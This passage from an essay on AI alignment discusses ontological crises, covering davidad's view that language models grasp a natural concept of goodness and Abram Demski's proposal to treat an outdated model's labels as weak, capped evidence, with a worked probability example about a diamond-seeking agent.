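The AI safety researcher known as davidad is much more optimistic. In the online exchange *Dialogue*, he claims that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models went from mirroring human values to grasping a natural concept of goodness. He also suggests that the most efficient way for an AI to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and then correct them. If so, a diamond-seeking agent would probably keep something recognizable as "diamond". But whether its goal survived could depend on what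 the correction changed. His comparison is also between separately trained models, so it cannot show what happens to a goal when a single network's concepts change.

### Learning from a model that is known to be wrong

*Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (Demski, 2025) proposes a way for an agent to learn from an old model without trusting it completely. Students benefit from learning Newtonian physics before quantum mechanics, even though the earlier theory is wrong, and Abram Demski asks what they should take from it. He thinks progress on this question would also be progress on ontological crises. LessWrong lists the post under "Ontological Crisis", along with Armstrong's 2016 note.

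The title refers to a technique in which a weaker AI model labels examples and a stronger model trains on the labels. The stronger model can outperform the weaker one if it cannot copy the weaker model's mistakes without making errors elsewhere. But Demski expects this advantage to disappear when the gap between the models is large enough, because the stronger model can then learn the mistakes as well.

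He suggests treating the old model's labels as weak evidence and limiting their total influence. Suppose the diamond-seeking agent has acquired better concepts and now gives odds of 1 to 10 that a glass copy is a diamond, but its old model labels every copy a diamond. If each label doubled the odds, ten labels would raise the probability from 9% to 99%. If each further label had less effect, so that all of them together could at most quadruple the odds, the probability would never exceed 29%. The old labels would still influence the agent but could not outweigh strong evidence from elsewhere.

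Demski's proposal differs from the translations of de Blanc and of Ricciardi and colleagues, which try to match the old model as closely as possible. It would suit an agent whose old concept was roughly right but contained mistakes. Someone would still have to decide how much influence the old model should have, and Demski admits that he worked out the formal details in a hurry.

He also says his proposal does not seem to offer any additional hope for generalization across distribution shifts. If he is right about both points, a method could help an agent carry its goal into a better ontology without making it less likely to misgeneralize in a new environment. That would count against the version of the reduction claim in which the two problems have the same remedy. However, nobody has yet tested the proposal on an agent whose concepts change.
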